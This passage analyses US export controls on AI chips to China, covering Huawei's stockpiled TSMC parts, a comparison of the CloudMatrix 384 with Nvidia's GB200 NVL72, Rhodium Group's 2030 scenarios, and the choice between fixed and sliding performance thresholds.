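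Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls. Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAIR, to get TSMC to make processor parts for its Ascend chips, despite American rules against it. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of these parts at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024, which would be enough for about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, since each contains two. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* shows that estimates of Chinese production vary widely depending on whether they include this stockpile. US officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while forecasts that included the parts from TSMC reached 700,000 or more.

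Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips make the lag shorter than it would be under well-enforced thresholds. But some of the lag would probably exist without any controls, because American companies started earlier and have more money. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. It attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips, but differences in the companies' revenues must also contribute.

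### Huawei's clusters

A company that cannot make the fastest chip can link a larger number of slower ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables, so that they work almost like one large server. Its usual competitor is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The research company SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in a report published in April 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
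|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | about 300 | about 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 560 | about 145 |

Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast but uses nearly four times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. This is a modest handicap in China, which has plenty of power. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $170,000 a year, which is little compared with the price of the system.

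The greater problem is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as Nvidia's rack. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would produce twice as many chips as the highest public estimates. Even under that assumption, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of a larger successor by 2027, while Nvidia would make enough chips for almost 300,000 racks.

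The quality gap is growing too. In late 2025, the best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and the companies' published plans imply that the ratio will reach 17 by the second half of 2027. The chips that Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C. Separate controls on chip-making equipment probably explain much of this, because they keep Chinese factories from using more advanced processes. The thresholds in 3A090 prevent Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips to make up the shortage, but they do not affect what Huawei can make.

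### The case that controls build up Chinese suppliers

Nvidia argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because they have used its programming system, CUDA, for years. If they cannot buy the chips, they have to adapt their software to Huawei's system, and then have less reason to switch back. Huawei gains customers, revenue and experience, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in 2025 when he defended H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

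There are signs of such a shift. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a widely used open-source program can now run DeepSeek V4 Pro on several of Huawei's systems. It quotes an analyst who expects the halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. China's Commerce Ministry says the limit on rented computing interferes with normal trade and disrupts the global chip supply chain.

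Chinese claims are more modest about the most advanced models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert quoted by Tao, said the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He expects China to do as well or better at making AI cheap and widely available. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

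Test results partly support this. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. At list prices, one of the British simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and $1.19 with V4 Pro. However, V4 Pro did not get as far, and a low price may not cover a company's costs.

Selling China more American chips would probably not stop it from building its own chip industry now. Rhodium Group argues that this policy might have worked before October 2022, but that Beijing has since made self-reliance a matter of national security. In 2024, for example, Beijing introduced energy efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations.

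Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 also help test the argument. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms would have.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with regulated renting | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are right that strict chip controls make Chinese production grow fast and that a looser policy would keep it slow, the United States would have a fivefold advantage in computing power by 2030 under either policy. Under strict controls, Nvidia would still lose its Chinese sales and the US government would lose some leverage. If Chinese production depends mostly on other things, such as equipment controls and Beijing's own subsidies, strict chip controls give the United States a much larger advantage.

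The two sides also disagree about how much a lead of several months matters. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could make a short lead decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards AI building its successors as another step in ordinary development. A short lead has some practical value even if this never happens. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can download a similarly capable model that has no effective safeguards.

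### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The right threshold depends on the aim. Rhodium Group distinguishes two policies, which it calls freeze-in-place and sliding scale. Under a freeze, the limit stays fixed while American chips improve, so the gap keeps growing. Under a sliding scale, the United States raises the limit as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can keep competing in China.

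The October 2022 rules began the freeze. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". For this purpose, the exact threshold matters little, as long as it is low enough to hinder AI development and high enough to spare ordinary products.

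Huawei's 910C has a TPP of 12,032, two and a half times the limit of 4,800. The threshold therefore no longer keeps China from having chips that fast, but it forces Chinese companies to rely on domestic ones, which are scarce. A supporter of the freeze would keep the limit at 4,800 until China could make such chips in large quantities.

A sliding limit needs something to follow. If the aim is to keep China a set distance behind the United States, officials can start from the best American chip. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 56,000. If TPP doubles every 1.43 years, as 16-bit speed did up to 2025, a lag of two years means dividing by about 2.6:

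56,000 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 21,500

This is close to the limit of 21,000 that BIS chose for case-by-case review in January 2026, although BIS based its number on an existing AMD chip. To keep the lag at two years, BIS would have to raise the limit by about 60 per cent a year.

If the aim is to compete with Huawei, the limit should instead follow Huawei's best chip, the 910C. Its performance on paper would put the limit at about 12,000, but it reportedly achieves only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance in practice, which suggests a limit nearer 9,500. The H200, at about 15,800, is well above both. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei does not plan to have a better chip than the H200 until the end of 2027, so by this standard the United States approved the H200 about two years too early.

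Officials would also have to decide how many chips count as a real alternative. The same problem arose in the 1995 supercomputer study, and it is still hard because estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. Rhodium points out that a sliding scale also rewards Beijing for supporting Huawei, because every better Chinese chip gives the United States a reason to allow the sale of a better American one.
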